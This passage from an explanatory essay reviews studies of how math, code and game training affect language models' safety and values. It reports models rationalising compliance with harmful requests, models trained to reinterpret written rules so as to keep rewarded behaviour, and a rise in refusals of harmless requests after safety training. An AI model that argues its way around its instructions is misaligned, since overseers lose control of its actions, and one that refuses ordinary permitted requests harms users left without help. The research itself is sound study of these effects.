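Most of Yong and Bach's models learned at least partly by imitation. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation did much more damage outside math than reinforcement learning did. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested the effect of RLVR separately. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on math or code, using five sets of harmful prompts. Harmful answers did not become noticeably more common after RLVR at either 7 or 32 billion parameters. They became more common in two 32-billion-parameter models trained by imitation, including a larger version of s1.1-7B.

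Huan and colleagues' math-only model seems to contradict this, because it was trained by reinforcement learning and still gave many unsafe answers. But Yong and Bach may have compared it with the wrong starting model. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, while Yong and Bach list the starting model only as Qwen3. If Yong and Bach measured the finished Qwen3 assistant, the math-only model may never have had the safety training it appears to have lost. Its traces contain excuses, such as a supposed educational purpose, but these aren't good evidence that the math training caused them.

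Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should leave safety alone. For any given prompt, they prove that

> change in safety ≤ |covariance of safety and w| / average of w

where *w* is a weight that grows with an answer's chance of earning the reward. Suppose a model gives a safe and an unsafe answer equally often. If both have the same weight, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. If the unsafe answer has twice the weight of the safe one, the model will give it two thirds of the time, and the share of safe answers falls from 50% to 33%. A harmful request is not a math problem, so no answer to it earns a math reward, all the weights are equal, and safety should stay where it was.

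The theorem finds the best response to each prompt separately, so it leaves out transfer between prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for math problems and harmful requests, so training on one can change how it handles the other. The theorem's argument would also rule out a habit of checking learned on math carrying over to moral questions.

The experiments by Cho and colleagues are therefore more informative than their theorem. The team trained its own models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that take only a few steps to solve. These models may rarely write the long traces in which self-persuasion occurs, so reinforcement learning on harder problems could have a different effect.

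### What fifty safety examples repaired

Yong and Bach then found that a small amount of safety data could prevent reasoning training's effect on the models' refusals. They retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to its 1,000 reasoning examples. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and accuracy in math and science held up. Unsafe answers from a Llama model trained on the same mixture fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

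The excuses were much more persistent. About 37% of the repaired model's safe answers still followed a trace in which the model tried to persuade itself, well within the 20% to 60% range for unsafe answers from the unrepaired models. The same kind of excuse came before compliance in one model and refusal in another, so the excuse can't have decided the outcome. The model's overall willingness to comply seems to have mattered more, and Yong and Bach found lower scores on their compliance measure after the repair.

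The 37% could reflect evaluation, since the model raised an argument for complying and rejected it. Or the model may now refuse anything that sounds dangerous, whatever its reasoning trace contains. Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process, can help distinguish these explanations. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before and after training on STAR-1, the full set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach drew their 50. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 36.4%, which looks more like general reluctance than better judgment. Training on 50 examples may cause less of this reluctance than training on 1,000, but Yong and Bach's safety tests can't show how much it caused because they contained only requests that the model should refuse.

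The examples also teach models to apply a policy, which is narrower than moral evaluation. In a typical trace, the model names the policy that covers the request, recalls what it forbids and explains why the request falls under it. This works well when there is a policy, but the office worker has no rule for deciding whether kindness to a colleague outweighs fairness to an employer, so a model trained this way would have no policy to recall.

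Yong and Bach mixed the safety examples into the reasoning training, but developers often add safety training afterwards. That order can also work, though it may reduce reasoning accuracy. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), later training on the STAR-1 safety dataset left reasoning accuracy about the same, while training on two other safety datasets lowered it, especially on AIME problems. The paper favors reinforcement learning for this stage.

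Later safety training is therefore one more reason why a finished model's refusals, whether careful or excessive, reveal little about its math training.

### Rewarded for a choice, then told to make the other

The inclination in Yong and Bach's models was a side effect, but Howe and Carroll created one deliberately. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for a behavior, then gave it written rules against that behavior. In one of their five settings, they rewarded compliance with harmful requests. In the other four, the model made everyday choices, and they rewarded it for preferring safe options, risky options, smaller rewards now, or larger rewards later, each in a separate run.

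For every training question, the model wrote 16 responses, and Howe and Carroll used a training method called KTO to make responses like the best one more likely and responses like the worst one less likely. After each of ten rounds, they tested the model on about 60 new questions, this time with the opposing rules in its prompt. In all five settings, the model followed the rules less as training went on, and in its traces it increasingly reinterpreted them to fit what it had learned to do. In the expense claim case, the equivalent would be a model that had learned to recommend a private word, was told to report every false claim, and decided that a private word is a kind of report.

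Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). To test these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 traces from a single setting. The two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When scores of 1 and 2 counted as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

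The judge's ratings agree well with a person's, but they could both reflect rule-breaking rather than motivated reasoning. During training, fully genuine reasoning declined closely in step with rule-following. A judge or person who rated a trace as motivated whenever it led to a forbidden choice would produce much the same curve. For the four preference settings, the main test also told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the rules, which comes close to asking for justification. Howe and Carroll therefore repeated the test with a plain instruction to follow the rules. The models obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased during training, though less smoothly.

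The best evidence is that when the rules called for the opposite, the model rewarded for safe choices and the model rewarded for risky ones each still argued for the kind of choice it had been rewarded for. Both started as the same model and faced questions from the same collection, so only the difference in rewards could explain why one favored safety and the other risk.

In the four preference settings, a program gave a reward of 1 for the favored option and 0 otherwise, just as a checker does in math. But the program checked for a preference rather than a correct answer, so the model's reasoning couldn't change which option was rewarded. The experiments show how justification develops when training and instructions conflict, but not that math training has this effect. Howe and Carroll ask whether the effect would be weaker on tasks the model needs reasoning to solve. They ran each experiment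 only once, on a single small model.

A newer study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), found similar results in a larger model. It used reinforcement learning to reward misbehavior in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and in models that had earlier been trained to have a particular character. After 120 training steps, the character-trained models argued that the rule didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers. gpt-oss-20b did so before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all. The character-trained models also called the request harmful, or asked whether they should answer it, before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b.

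The models that reasoned most about right and wrong also made the most excuses. A model has no reason to argue its way around a rule unless it has some commitment to that rule. This may partly explain why Yong and Bach's models also made excuses, since most had probably kept some commitment to the rules they were breaking.

### When narrow training leaves values intact or improves them

Code training doesn't always weaken a model's values. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) first trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then further trained copies of it on either code or general requests for help, and tested the copies on ANIMA, a set of questions about the treatment of animals, with a judge model scoring the answers.

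| Further training | Method | ANIMA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% |
| General help | Imitation | 35.7% |
| Code | Imitation | 65.2% |
| General help | Reinforcement learning | 15.4% |
| Code | Reinforcement learning | 30.3% |

After training to imitate code, the score differed from the earlier one by 5 points on 30 questions, which could easily be chance. Training on general help lowered the score a great deal. Seawell and colleagues suggest that general help competes with compassion for the same internal representations, while code uses different ones.

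The reinforcement learning results are much less encouraging. Training on code cut the score in half, though it still did less harm than training on general help. The reward for code came from a reward model rather than from running the code, so this wasn't RLVR. Code and general-help training also used different reward models, which could explain some of the gap between them.

The general-help data may have been poor, since it contained known errors. About a tenth of the outputs the researchers inspected after imitation were partly garbled, and the score on ANIMA's control questions dropped from 56% to 22%. Without a third subject for comparison, the study can't show whether code protects values or training on this particular data damaged the whole model.

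On MORU, a broader test of moral reasoning, the code-trained model scored 71.9% in English and the model trained on general help scored 46.4%. When Seawell and colleagues tested the models in English, Malay and Hindi together, the gap in English fell to 2.8 points, which could be chance. Both tests measure which considerations an answer mentions, not whether they affected its advice.

Training on numerical games can even improve moral behavior, if the reward has a moral purpose. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, trained a model only on such games, with no moral language but with explicitly moral rewards. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated text environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games that were about as complex as the model could handle. In a public goods game, four players might each have 10 coins, and whatever they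 put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally. A player who puts in all 10 gets 5 back, but the group gains 10.

The same process can also make behavior worse. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The model learned to betray a cooperative opponent, and it then behaved more selfishly in other tasks, such as dividing money with someone. An earlier paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used moral rewards in the same game to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what the model learned carried over to similar games.

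These studies support one part of the hopeful view, that practice with numbers can change how a model treats people. But the models seem to have carried over the disposition that earned the reward, cooperative in one case and selfish in another. None of the three papers reports that the models became better at weighing reasons. A reward for correct sums favors neither cooperation nor selfishness, but it does favor answering over not answering. If math training gives a model any inclination that it later argues for, the most likely one is to do what it was asked.
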